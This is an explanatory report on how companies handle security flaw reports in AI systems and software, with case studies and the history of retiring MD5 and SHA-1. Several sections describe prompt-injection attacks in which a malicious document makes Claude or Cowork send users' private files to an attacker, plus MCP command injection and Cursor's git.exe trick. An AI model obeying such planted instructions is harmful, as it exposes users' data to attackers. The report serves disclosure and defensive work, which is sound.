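To qualify for OpenAI's bounty, an attack that takes over an agent must work at least 50% of the time. This threshold saves analysts a lot of checking. Five tries give a 97% chance of seeing an attack succeed if it works half the time, but an attack that works 5% of the time takes 59 tries for a 95% chance. The rule also excludes reports from people who run a message hundreds of times and submit the one success. Other companies have similar rules, and five in Piao and colleagues' study excluded flaws they couldn't reproduce reliably.

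A failure can be rare in testing and still happen often in a popular product. If an agent fails 5% of the time and people use it a million times, it fails 50,000 times.

An estimate of how often an attack succeeds should count only the uses in which the agent encounters the attacker's text. If that happens in one use out of 10,000, a million uses lead to 100 encounters and, at a 5% success rate, five failures. An attacker can increase that number by spreading the text more widely or by trying again. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent attempts. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain whether a batch of 14 messages would count as one attack.

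The threshold also becomes harder to meet as defences improve. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, Anthropic puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 1% after its defences. If OpenAI's agents resisted equally well, a typical attack would fall far short of 50% but would still succeed about 10,000 times in a million encounters. A few attacks could work much more often than the average, and any that reached 50% would still qualify.

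When an attack's true success rate is near the threshold, chance can determine whether it appears to meet the rule. If an analyst makes ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will appear to meet the rule 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will appear to fail it 17% of the time. More attempts would reduce these errors, but the announcement doesn't specify how many to make.

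A theoretical report can't meet the rule, because nobody has run the attack on the product. If an assistant obeys only one planted command in 1,000, even a complete demonstration would not meet it either.

### Preamble's report of prompt injection in 2022

Three well-documented cases show how companies apply their scopes. All three reports included working demonstrations on real products, so none shows a company dismissing a purely theoretical report. In two of them, however, the largest harm was only predicted or estimated.

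On 3 May 2022, Preamble, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, told OpenAI that a user's text could override the instructions a developer had given to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Preamble had working examples on GPT-3 and sent more the next day. According to the timeline in Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. The timeline lists no further reply, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI rejected the report, worked on it or set it aside.

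Preamble kept the details private until September, when other people found the same weakness and posted examples. Willison (2022) named it "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and warned about products that mix a developer's instructions with text from strangers. Three days later a recruitment company released a Twitter bot built on GPT-3, and people quickly used the weakness to make it post nonsense and threats.

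Such embarrassments were about the worst that could happen then. Jeremy McHugh, Preamble's chief executive, concedes in *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that prompt injection "did not pose a critical threat" in 2022, because the models had no access to private databases and couldn't control a computer. The danger grew when companies connected models to files, email and the web.

Preamble had therefore demonstrated a small harm at level 4, while the large harm depended on products that nobody had built yet. A low severity rating would have been correct for GPT-3 but too low for those later products. McHugh wrote his account four years later, and his company sells protection against the attack, so the account is better evidence of what Preamble sent than of how clearly anyone foresaw the consequences.

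### Rehberger's report to Anthropic and the launch of Cowork

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported a flaw in Claude to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. He had found that a malicious document could make Claude send a user's private data to an attacker, even under default settings that limited which internet addresses Claude could reach. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, includes a video of the whole attack. The attack worked the first time he tried it, then failed for a long while until he changed the document. An analyst who tested the earlier version of the document during that time could easily have concluded there was no flaw.

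The reply, which came within an hour, called the problem a model safety issue and "explicitly out of scope." Rehberger argued that it was a security vulnerability, and on 30 October Anthropic agreed. It confirmed that flaws of this kind were in scope and admitted that his report had been closed because of a mistake in its process.

Eleven weeks later the weakness was still there. Anthropic had released Cowork, an agent that works with the files on a user's computer and is meant for people who don't write software. Two days after the release, the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use the same weakness to steal those files. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* calls the underlying flaws "known-but-unresolved." The first demonstration used Anthropic's weakest model, but according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days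 after Anthropic's launch*, the attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic had warned users that prompt injection was possible, advised them to keep sensitive files away from the agent, and asked them to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and gave this as a reason for publishing.

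Anthropic then said it would update the isolated environment in which Cowork runs, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026). *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, a personal blog post by Rentier Digital, reports that a partial fix arrived in mid-February. If that is right, the fix came more than three months after Rehberger's report. Anthropic had closed his report within an hour, but this added little to the delay because it reversed the decision within five days.

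### OX Security's report on the Model Context Protocol

In April 2026 OX Security, which sells software security tools, published a report on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI models to other programs. MCP lets an application start another program on the same machine by running a command. OX found that some applications let outsiders influence that command, which could give them control of the machine.

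OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes successful demonstrations on six live platforms and lists ten affected products with entries in the CVE register. OX also submitted a harmless test program to 11 online directories of MCP tools, and nine published it. The report's best-known number, up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, is an estimate. Whether a server is vulnerable depends on how its developer used MCP, and OX had not tested them all.

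Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected" and declined to change the protocol, though it didn't object to publication. LangChain, whose software helps developers build AI applications, and Microsoft gave similar answers, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability*. Anthropic was also no longer solely in charge of MCP, which it had donated to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*.

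Meanwhile, OX had made more than 30 disclosures to the individual projects. Three of the ten products on its list had patches. The dispute continued after publication. Forkast's *MCP ships 40 CVEs into a protocol about to lock them in* reports that US security agencies called the same part of MCP a structural risk in guidance from May and June.

### Reasons for closing a report

Piao and colleagues counted how many companies gave each reason for excluding AI flaws. Eight cited too little demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five cited poor reproducibility, four accepted a low risk, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw. The Rehberger and MCP cases add two more reasons: the problem concerns safety and not security, and users or developers are responsible for preventing it.

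Correctly classifying a report as a safety or security issue shows a company only which team should get it. Security engineers can repair a faulty permission check, but if a model misjudges a document, the people who train it may have to deal with the problem. Rehberger distinguishes the two this way: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." His own report was about security by that test, because an attacker caused the theft on purpose. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so that a report of a real flaw isn't closed because it went to the wrong team.

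The right way to classify a report sometimes depends on facts that nobody has checked yet. In 2026 Adam Uzonyi told OpenAI that ChatGPT had revealed other people's private data to him. This was a serious breach if the data was real, but a hallucination if the model had invented it, and most policies that mention hallucinations exclude them. An analyst who closes every report that looks like a hallucination will also close some about real leaks. Uzonyi (2026) writes in *URGENT* that OpenAI reopened his report, gave it the top priority rating and paid him $2,000.

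"Expected behaviour" can be a good reason to reject a report. A protocol that can start any program can start a harmful one, as can an operating system. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* points out that a malicious server program "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run," so the machine of a user who runs one is already compromised. Restricting what MCP can start would also remove flexibility that developers want. This reasoning is sound when the owner of the machine chooses the program. It is weaker for OX's demonstrations, where an outsider influenced the choice, because the owners probably did not expect that, even if MCP's designers did.

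When a company replies that a reported behaviour is expected, it confirms that the behaviour happens. This helps theoretical reports, because the company can no longer reject them for lack of proof. The remaining disagreement is about whether the design is acceptable, which a demonstration can't settle.

The argument from responsibility starts from the fact that a company can't know everything about how people use its product. Only the user knows which files are confidential, and an agent that couldn't open any files would be useless. Only an application's developer knows which inputs come from strangers, so LangChain expects developers to check them. GitHub excludes some prompt injection reports for similar reasons.

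This is convincing if the person can see the danger and easily avoid it. Developers who use MCP can at least read its documentation and check their inputs. Cowork's users can choose which folders to share, but they can't see instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, and the agent saves them little work if they have to watch it all the time. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Apostol that technically skilled people know how to isolate an agent or avoid a risky connection, but the people Cowork is meant for usually don't.

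The number of people who must act also matters. OX wanted MCP to block arbitrary commands by default and let developers turn them on with a clearly labelled setting. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of OX told TechTalks that the protocol could change "in a way that doesn't lose its utility." Some existing applications might stop working until their developers changed the setting, but the new default would protect applications whose developers never heard of the problem. Three of the ten listed products were patched, which suggests that fixes come slowly when they are left to each developer.

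Some flaws have no patch. OpenAI used to exclude model security problems from its bounty because they were not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly," and Google wrote in its policy that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible." A company that paid for every new jailbreak could keep buying examples of a weakness it already knew about.

The history of prompt injection supports this view. In 2022 Willison hoped that developers could prevent it by sending instructions and untrusted text to a model separately, as programmers do to protect databases. By April 2023 he thought this separation was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the existing kind of model.

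A company may still be able to limit the damage without fixing the model. Rehberger proposed a tighter restriction on Claude's network connections, which would have blocked his attack even if Claude had followed the document's instructions. An analyst should therefore check whether permissions, network limits or other software around the model could prevent the harm before closing a report as unpatchable. If nothing can, the company has a good reason not to pay a bounty, but its users still face the risk.

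Low impact is the most common reason in the study for excluding a report, and it is a fair reason to exclude a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, so the person who tricks the model is usually the only one who sees the result. That argument fails if the answer helps the user hurt someone else, and OpenAI's private bounties on biological risks cover that kind of jailbreak.

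A judgement about impact can also go out of date. Prompt injection could do little harm through GPT-3 in 2022, but by 2026 it could expose the files on someone's computer. A company that closes a report for low impact should record why the impact is low, for example because the model can't read email. Its staff can then reopen the report before they give the model access to email.

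## Disclosure deadlines and flaws that cannot be patched

A company can also accept a report and then leave it in a queue, so reporters set deadlines. They tell the company about the flaw privately and say they will publish on a certain date, whether or not a fix exists by then.

Suppose a vendor can write an emergency fix in one month for $300,000, or include the fix in its next regular release, six months away, for $50,000. While the flaw is secret, each month of delay costs the vendor about $5,000 because of the small chance that an attacker finds it. Once the flaw is public, each month costs $200,000 in lost customers and support calls. The table shows the vendor's total cost.

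| Choice | No deadline | Publication after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency fix | $305,000 | $305,000 |
| Regular release | $80,000 | $665,000 |

The vendor saves $225,000 by waiting if there is no deadline, but with a deadline, waiting costs it $360,000 more than hurrying. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, an economic model by Arora, Telang and Xu, calls the time before publication a "protected period." A body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, sets the length of this period to influence the vendor's behavior.

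The length of the disclosure period also affects how good the patch is, so the shortest deadline isn't always the best. *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw.

### How coordinated disclosure works

The alternative to a deadline is full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes the usual objection that attackers may learn of the flaw before anyone can defend against it. Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report and usually goes as follows.

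1. The reporter sends the vendor the details and a proposed publication date, commonly 90 days away.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and estimates how long a fix will take. The two sides may agree on a later date if the vendor is making progress.
3. The vendor releases the patch with an advisory. The reporter publishes the technical details then, or a little later so that users have time to install the patch.
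4. If the date passes without a patch, the reporter publishes anyway, preferably with advice on how users can protect themselves.

A coordinator helps when the vendor doesn't answer or when many vendors have the same flaw. It finds the right contacts, passes on the report and tries to get everyone to agree on one date. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, by Sridhar, Householder and colleagues, analyses records of 46,000 vulnerabilities and of 434,000 emails that had passed through one coordinator, CERT/CC, since 1993. A coordinator can't make a vendor write a patch, but it can publish a warning itself.

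Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made the fixed 90-day deadline well known after 2014. Since 2021 it has waited another 30 days before publishing the details if the vendor releases a patch in time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, about a week after each report, it announces the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. The announcement contains no technical details, so it puts some pressure on the vendor early without telling attackers where the flaw is.

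Vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws (93%) that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021, according to Lbath and colleagues. Project Zero's researchers are well-known experts who check their findings, so a less established reporter with the same deadline should expect vendors to fix a smaller share of the flaws they report.

### Whether disclosure makes vendors faster

The best-known measurement of how disclosure affects patching comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The paper combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of vulnerabilities, and used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment if it hasn't done so yet. Disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times.

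For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, half of all patches take more than 69 days. At 2.5% a day, half take more than 27 days.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, that open-source projects patched faster than closed-source vendors, and that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. A second data set gave consistent results. But reporters don't choose at random which flaws to publish early. If they tend to publish when they know a patch is nearly ready, the estimate is too high. The study measures how fast vendors patch, not how many attacks users suffer while they wait, so it can't show that disclosure leaves users safer overall.

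More recent figures suggest that vendors use most of the time they get. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians leave out flaws that vendors never fixed. The Chrome browser's team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, so some vendors could probably be faster.

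A deadline also has no effect on a company where nobody reads the report. Van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2023), in *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us*, found a weakness that let them send forged email in the name of many organisations. They reported it to public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, which the law requires to respond. Organisations with a disclosure policy did better than the others, but in half of the cases even they had not answered the report or solved the problem after 90 days.

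### Cursor's seven months

On 15 December 2025 Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, reported a flaw in Cursor, an AI programming tool. When a developer opened a project on Windows, Cursor searched several places, including the project's folder, for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. A stranger could put a malicious program called git.exe in a project, and Cursor would run it without the developer's approval. Mindgard demonstrated this by renaming the Windows calculator git.exe, and several calculators opened by themselves.

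According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, the first emails got no reply. Cursor's head of information security later said a failed automated process had kept the report from reaching HackerOne in the normal way, and invited Mindgard to resubmit it. HackerOne closed the second report as informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the flaw and said Cursor had the details. Mindgard heard nothing more and published on 14 July 2026.

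The explanation about the failed process is the only part of Cursor's side in this account. Developers often open a project just to read it, so Cursor's defence would be weak here if it argued that opening a stranger's code is always risky. The designers of the Model Context Protocol made a similar argument when they called the protocol's behaviour expected.

Mindgard waited 211 days before publishing, more than twice the usual 90, and the latest version it tested still had the flaw. The extra four months protected nobody and may have helped any attacker who had found the flaw independently. Publication exposed a trick that requires only renaming a file, but it also let users protect themselves. Mindgard advised companies to block programs in project folders that have the name the trick uses, and advised individuals to open unfamiliar projects only on an isolated virtual machine.

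### One flaw reported to 19 organisations

In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson found that a programmer could use invisible characters to hide malicious code in most programming languages. These characters exist so that computers can display Arabic or Hebrew next to English, but they can also make the code a person sees differ from the code the compiler turns into software.

*Trojan Source* describes how Boucher and Anderson wrote to 19 companies and organisations, starting on 25 July, and set a 99-day embargo. All 19 confirmed receipt, but only nine committed to a patch. Eleven had bug bounties, and five of those paid, with an average payment of about $2,246. Other replies ranged from quick dismissals to references to legal policies. Some people argued that a compiler's job is to compile code and that other tools should look for suspicious characters.

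The two researchers later used the episode as a natural experiment, since many vendors had received much the same report at about the same time. In *Talking Trojan* (2022), they compared firms with nonprofits, and firms that handled the report themselves with firms that outsourced it. In a blog post of the same name on Light Blue Touchpaper that year, they complained that each vendor wanted the report through a different channel and that many open-source projects had no process for keeping a report secret.

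They also warn that bug bounties can conflict with coordination among vendors. Companies that run bounty programmes typically deal only with the reporter and want the flaw kept quiet, while a coordinator needs to share the report. CERT/CC accepted the case on the day the researchers asked, 46 days into the embargo, and gave the affected vendors access to VINCE, its shared message system.

Sharing also makes leaks more likely. Boucher and Anderson found that two recipients had experimented with the technique in public before the embargo ended.

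### OpenAI's plan for flaws that its models find

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is reasonable if nobody else is likely to find it in that time. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year, or about 1.4% in 90 days. The rate is probably higher now because of AI tools. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks. It was in PHP, a language that runs most websites, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. The maintainers of Linux now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

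The security company Calif found a PHP flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers, Wiz, Cloudflare and others to prepare protections before the announcement. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that the process broke down at release. Companies hurried to install the patches, and many sites shut down beforehand as a precaution.

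OpenAI then proposed a general plan for handling serious flaws in widely used software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the plan's five stages. First, the maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, write a fix, and use AI models to search for ways around it. Second, organisations that can protect many users, such as hosting companies, get early notice so that they can test their own defences. Governments are notified third, and more distributors and operators fourth. Fifth, after the patch is released, the participants publish guidance and help people install the patch.

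The maintainers decide who hears about the flaw early. They consider whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. They would change the timetable if the flaw leaked or attackers started using it. OpenAI has asked for advice on how long to wait before publication.

This plan adds to OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other organisations' software. A security engineer reviews each report, and OpenAI normally publishes only if the vendor agrees, with exceptions if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the vendor doesn't respond. The policy sets no strict timeline, which is easier on small open-source projects, but a vendor that doesn't know when delay will start to harm it has less reason to hurry.

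A strict deadline would cause other problems when reports arrive in bulk. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 506 of the 2,118 flaws that Patch the Planet had reported, or 24%, according to Lbath and colleagues. They had fixed 5% of 3,216 that Anthropic sent to them directly. Some of these reports were recent or concerned minor flaws. But if the deadline for all of Patch the Planet's reports had passed by then, disclosure would have exposed about three unpatched flaws for each patched one.

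### Flaws without a patch

In the first example, a deadline puts pressure on the vendor because a fix ends the monthly cost of $200,000. If no fix exists, the vendor will pay that cost whatever it does, so the deadline gives it no reason to choose differently.

Many AI flaws cannot be patched. A company can block a particular prompt, but another one that works often turns up the same day, according to *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an essay on a security researcher's blog. Retraining a model can reduce a whole family of failures, but it is slow and can change unrelated behaviour. It is also hard to tell when the company has met the deadline. If an attack's success rate falls from 5% to 1%, the company and the person who reported it can disagree about whether the flaw has been fixed.

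This is worse when a flaw affects several developers. Suppose a jailbreak works on the models of five companies, and each has an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days, independently of the others. The chance that all five will fix it in time is only 33%. If the reporter publishes on time, the users of at least one company will probably be unprotected. If the reporter waits for the slowest company, the deadline no longer pressures companies to act quickly.

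Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed three changes to deal with such problems. The first is a standard flaw report, with rules of conduct for researchers. The second is for developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and give researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. The third is a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

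*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary by Longpre and Appel, recommends that a report about a model's output state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. Both sides could then agree in advance on a target, such as fewer than one failure in 1,000 attempts, which would help settle whether a company has met a deadline. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies concerned. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the period before publication and handle requests to extend it.

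FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and another group built a year later, can already send a report to several companies at once, but someone would still have to negotiate a common disclosure date, as CERT/CC does for software. The standard report also includes steps for reproducing the flaw, which companies look for first and which a person with only an argument would have to leave out.

### Whether to publish prompts that work

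The essay on prompt injection argues that private reporting is the wrong response to a flaw that vendors can't fix. Blocking the reported prompt protects hardly anyone, and announcing a "fix" makes users think they are safe. The essay compares prompt injection to malware. When defenders find a new virus, they share its hash, a short code that identifies the file, as soon as they can, rather than privately reporting the virus to Microsoft as a vulnerability in Windows. The essay recommends private disclosure only for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which the vendor can correct.

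Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) is more cautious. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, divides its findings into two categories. To count as a security vulnerability, a finding must be reproducible, clearly undesirable and useful to an attacker in the near term, and it must have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless the developer is making an honest effort and both agree to wait longer. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

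Everything else counts as a behavioural flaw, such as a model that flatters its users or detects when it is being tested. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to publish and whether to give notice. It considers whether the developer is likely to fix the problem in a reasonable time and whether secrecy would make the public safer. For example, if a chatbot gives bad advice to people in distress, publishing the flaw helps them choose another product and does little to help attackers.

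Transluce and the essay agree that notifying a developer privately makes the most sense when the developer can fix the flaw. They differ on dangerous flaws that nobody can fix. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall. It also treats universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden request, as security vulnerabilities, although they probably have no complete fix.

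The comparison with malware is weakest on whether publication helps attackers. Defenders can identify a virus from its hash, which nobody can use to rebuild the virus, but a published prompt is the attack itself. A hash of the prompt would be safe to publish but nearly useless, because an attacker could avoid a match by changing one word. The malware that defenders share is also usually in circulation already, while a researcher's new prompt may be known to nobody else.

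Publishing a working prompt helps attackers more when another is hard to find. If a competent tester could find another in an afternoon, publication changes little and gives users a concrete example of the risk. But publishing a prompt that took a team of experts two months to find saves an attacker that time. A researcher could check this before publishing by describing the weakness to a colleague, without sharing the prompt, and timing how long the colleague takes to produce one. The researcher could also publish the success rate and the design fault, which are most of what users need to know.

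### Deadlines for arguments and calculations

Nobody can reasonably demand a patch by a certain date for an unconfirmed flaw. The reporter can still demand that the company say which of the report's assumptions it rejects or what it will do to limit the damage.

In the email assistant calculation, 1,000 messages give an attacker a 63% chance of success. The company might reply that it blocks any sender after 20 suspicious messages, which cuts that sender's chance to 2%. The researcher might answer that an attacker with 50 addresses can still send 1,000 messages and so still has a 63% chance. Neither has run the attack, but they now disagree only about whether the company can recognise 50 addresses as one attacker, which its engineers can test.

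Publication puts less pressure on a company when the flaw has not been demonstrated. A company loses customers after publication because they believe the flaw is real, and an unconfirmed argument may convince few of them. A reporter with a good reputation has more influence, and a large customer could insist on seeing the company's answer before renewing its contract.

Answering reports also takes time. The team in the earlier example received 80 reports without a proof of concept each week. If each reasoned answer took half an hour, the team would spend 40 of its 100 hours writing answers. It could reduce that time by promising an answer only to reports that name a specific assumption its engineers can check.

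Publishing an argument after the deadline is usually less dangerous than publishing a working attack, since an attacker would still have to build one. L0pht's password arithmetic was an exception, because anyone with the scrambled passwords could use it to guess them. In such a case the reporter can announce that the company has been warned and when its deadline expires, as Project Zero does in its trial. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI similarly announced weaknesses in cryptography without naming the algorithms. But OpenAI warned in its October plan that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability," and a theoretical flaw may consist of a single idea that an expert could guess from the name of the product.

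## When cryptographers warned before any attack

Cryptographers act on level 2 evidence more regularly than anyone else in computer security. They stop recommending an algorithm when somebody calculates that breaking it takes less work than its designers promised, even if nobody can yet carry out the attack. Companies often take much longer to stop using it. MD5 and SHA-1, which once protected most secure websites, both took more than ten years to go from the first warning to withdrawal.

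MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different files with the same code.

Collisions are dangerous because a digital signature covers only the code. An attacker who can produce a collision can get a company to sign a harmless file, then attach the signature to a harmful one.

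Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than codes, so security depends on how hard they are to find. An attacker who tries files at random needs about 2^(n/2) attempts to find a collision in an n-bit code. That is about 2^64 attempts for MD5, which has a 128-bit code, and 2^80 for SHA-1, which has a 160-bit code. Cryptographers call any method that needs fewer attempts an attack, whether or not anyone can run it.

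### Why less work counts as evidence

The table shows how long an attacker's computers, making a trillion attempts per second, would take to find a collision in SHA-1, first at the strength its designers intended and then after two results from 2005.

| Attempts needed | Time |
|---|---|
| 2^80 (as designed) | 38,000 years |
| 2^69 (February 2005) | 19 years |
| 2^63 (August 2005) | 107 days |

The 2005 calculations brought forward the date when somebody could afford to find a SHA-1 collision, though nobody found one that year. Anyone could revise their estimate of that date as computers became cheaper. Later researchers could also improve on the published method, and any improvement would make SHA-1 permanently easier to break. "Attacks only get better," as the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) writes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*.

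A calculation is harder to confirm than a finished attack. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one result of each kind, which researchers at Anthropic used Claude to find in July 2026. One weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The other improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the HAWK code against a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover keys within hours. The AES result needs a proof, which a computer can check, but human experts may still have to check that the theorem was stated correctly. An institution that wants to act on calculations therefore needs people who can read them.

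### MD5 from 1996 to 2012

| Date | Event | Work for a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Ronald Rivest publishes MD5 | 2^64 by design |
| 1996 | Hans Dobbertin finds a collision in MD5's main component, with a starting value that MD5 itself doesn't use | No figure for the full algorithm |
| 2004 | Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues present collisions in the full algorithm | About 2^39 |
| 2008 | Seven researchers forge a certificate authority | About 2^50, for a more flexible kind of collision |
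| 2012 | Investigators discover the Flame malware, which used a forged Microsoft certificate | Never published |

Dobbertin's result suggested that a break of MD5 was coming, though it wasn't itself a break. Within months, RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a company Rivest had co-founded, advised against using MD5 in new products that depended on avoiding collisions. SHA-1 was already available as a replacement. By 2004, Wang's method had cut the work of finding a collision by a factor of 2^25, or about 34 million, and a large computer could find one in about an hour.

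Four years later, some certificate authorities, the companies that sign the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine, still used MD5. The seven researchers used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to prepare a collision, then bought an ordinary website certificate from one of these companies, RapidSSL. They copied its signature onto a forged certificate that made them a certificate authority themselves. The forged certificate would have let them impersonate any secure website, so they set its expiry date in the past to make it harmless. VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped signing RapidSSL certificates with MD5 on the day the researchers presented the attack.

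Microsoft had also left MD5 in a licensing service for business customers. Flame, a spying program found mostly in the Middle East, used a collision to forge a certificate from that service and pass itself off as a Windows update. In June 2012, 16 years after Dobbertin's warning, Microsoft revoked the certificates involved.

### SHA-1 from 2005 to 2017

| Date | Event | Work for a collision |
|---|---|---|
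| 1995 | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SHA-1 | 2^80 by design |
| February 2005 | Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announce a theoretical attack | 2^69 |
| August 2005 | Wang announces an improvement | 2^63 |
| October 2015 | Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin find a collision in SHA-1's main component | They price a full collision at $75,000 to $120,000 |
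| February 2017 | Researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam publish two PDF files with the same code | About 2^63 |

NIST had published SHA-2, a family of replacements for SHA-1, in 2002. By 2004 it planned to phase out SHA-1 by 2010 because computers were getting faster. In March 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical and to use SHA-2 after 2010. It later allowed SHA-1 signatures until the end of 2013.

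Websites moved more slowly. In October 2012 Schneier published an estimate by Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. A year later Microsoft announced that Windows would reject SHA-1 website certificates from 2017. Google's Chrome browser began to show warnings for some of these certificates, and certificate authorities agreed to stop issuing them from January 2016. Chrome stopped accepting them in January 2017, about a month before Google and CWI published the collision.

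Institutions without a deadline were less prepared. For example, when the WebKit browser project added the two colliding PDFs to its code archive as a test, the archive's software stopped working properly because it relied on SHA-1.

| Institution | Time from first warning | What moved it |
|---|---|---|
| VeriSign (MD5) | 12 years | A forged certificate authority |
| Microsoft's licensing service (MD5) | 16 years | Malware |
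| NIST (SHA-1) | 13 months to tell agencies to switch, nearly nine years to forbid new signatures | The calculation and an existing plan |
| Browser makers (SHA-1) | 12 years to reject certificates | Falling cost estimates |

MD5 and SHA-1 both had replacements when the first warnings came, so having a replacement wasn't enough to get companies to switch. Two other things helped the switch from SHA-1. The 2005 result estimated how much computation an attack would take, so people could work out what it would cost and when it would become practical. Dobbertin's result on MD5 gave reason to worry but no such estimate. Browser makers also enforced the switch, so a website that kept its old certificate would lose visitors. The comparison is a little unfair to the people who dealt with MD5, since those who withdrew SHA-1 had already seen MD5 exploited in the forged certificate authority and Flame.

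### Preparing for a machine that doesn't exist

Two computers that have never communicated before usually use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key. The common kinds, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer, which calculates with the states of quantum particles, could solve these problems quickly. No quantum computer that large has been built.

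NIST asked for replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. The White House estimated in 2024 that switching to the new standards would cost US civilian agencies about $7.1 billion by 2035, not counting military and intelligence systems.

The estimated size of the machine an attacker would need has meanwhile fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under one million.

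*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how NIST will retire the old algorithms. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, discouraging their use but still allowing it (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). It will forbid them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

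### When to start

Waiting for the machine would be too late, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once it exists. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a simple rule for this problem. If data must stay secret for x years, migration takes y years, and the threat arrives in z years, an organisation is safe only if

x + y ≤ z.

The last message under the old system goes out when the migration ends, y years from the start, and must stay secret for another x years.

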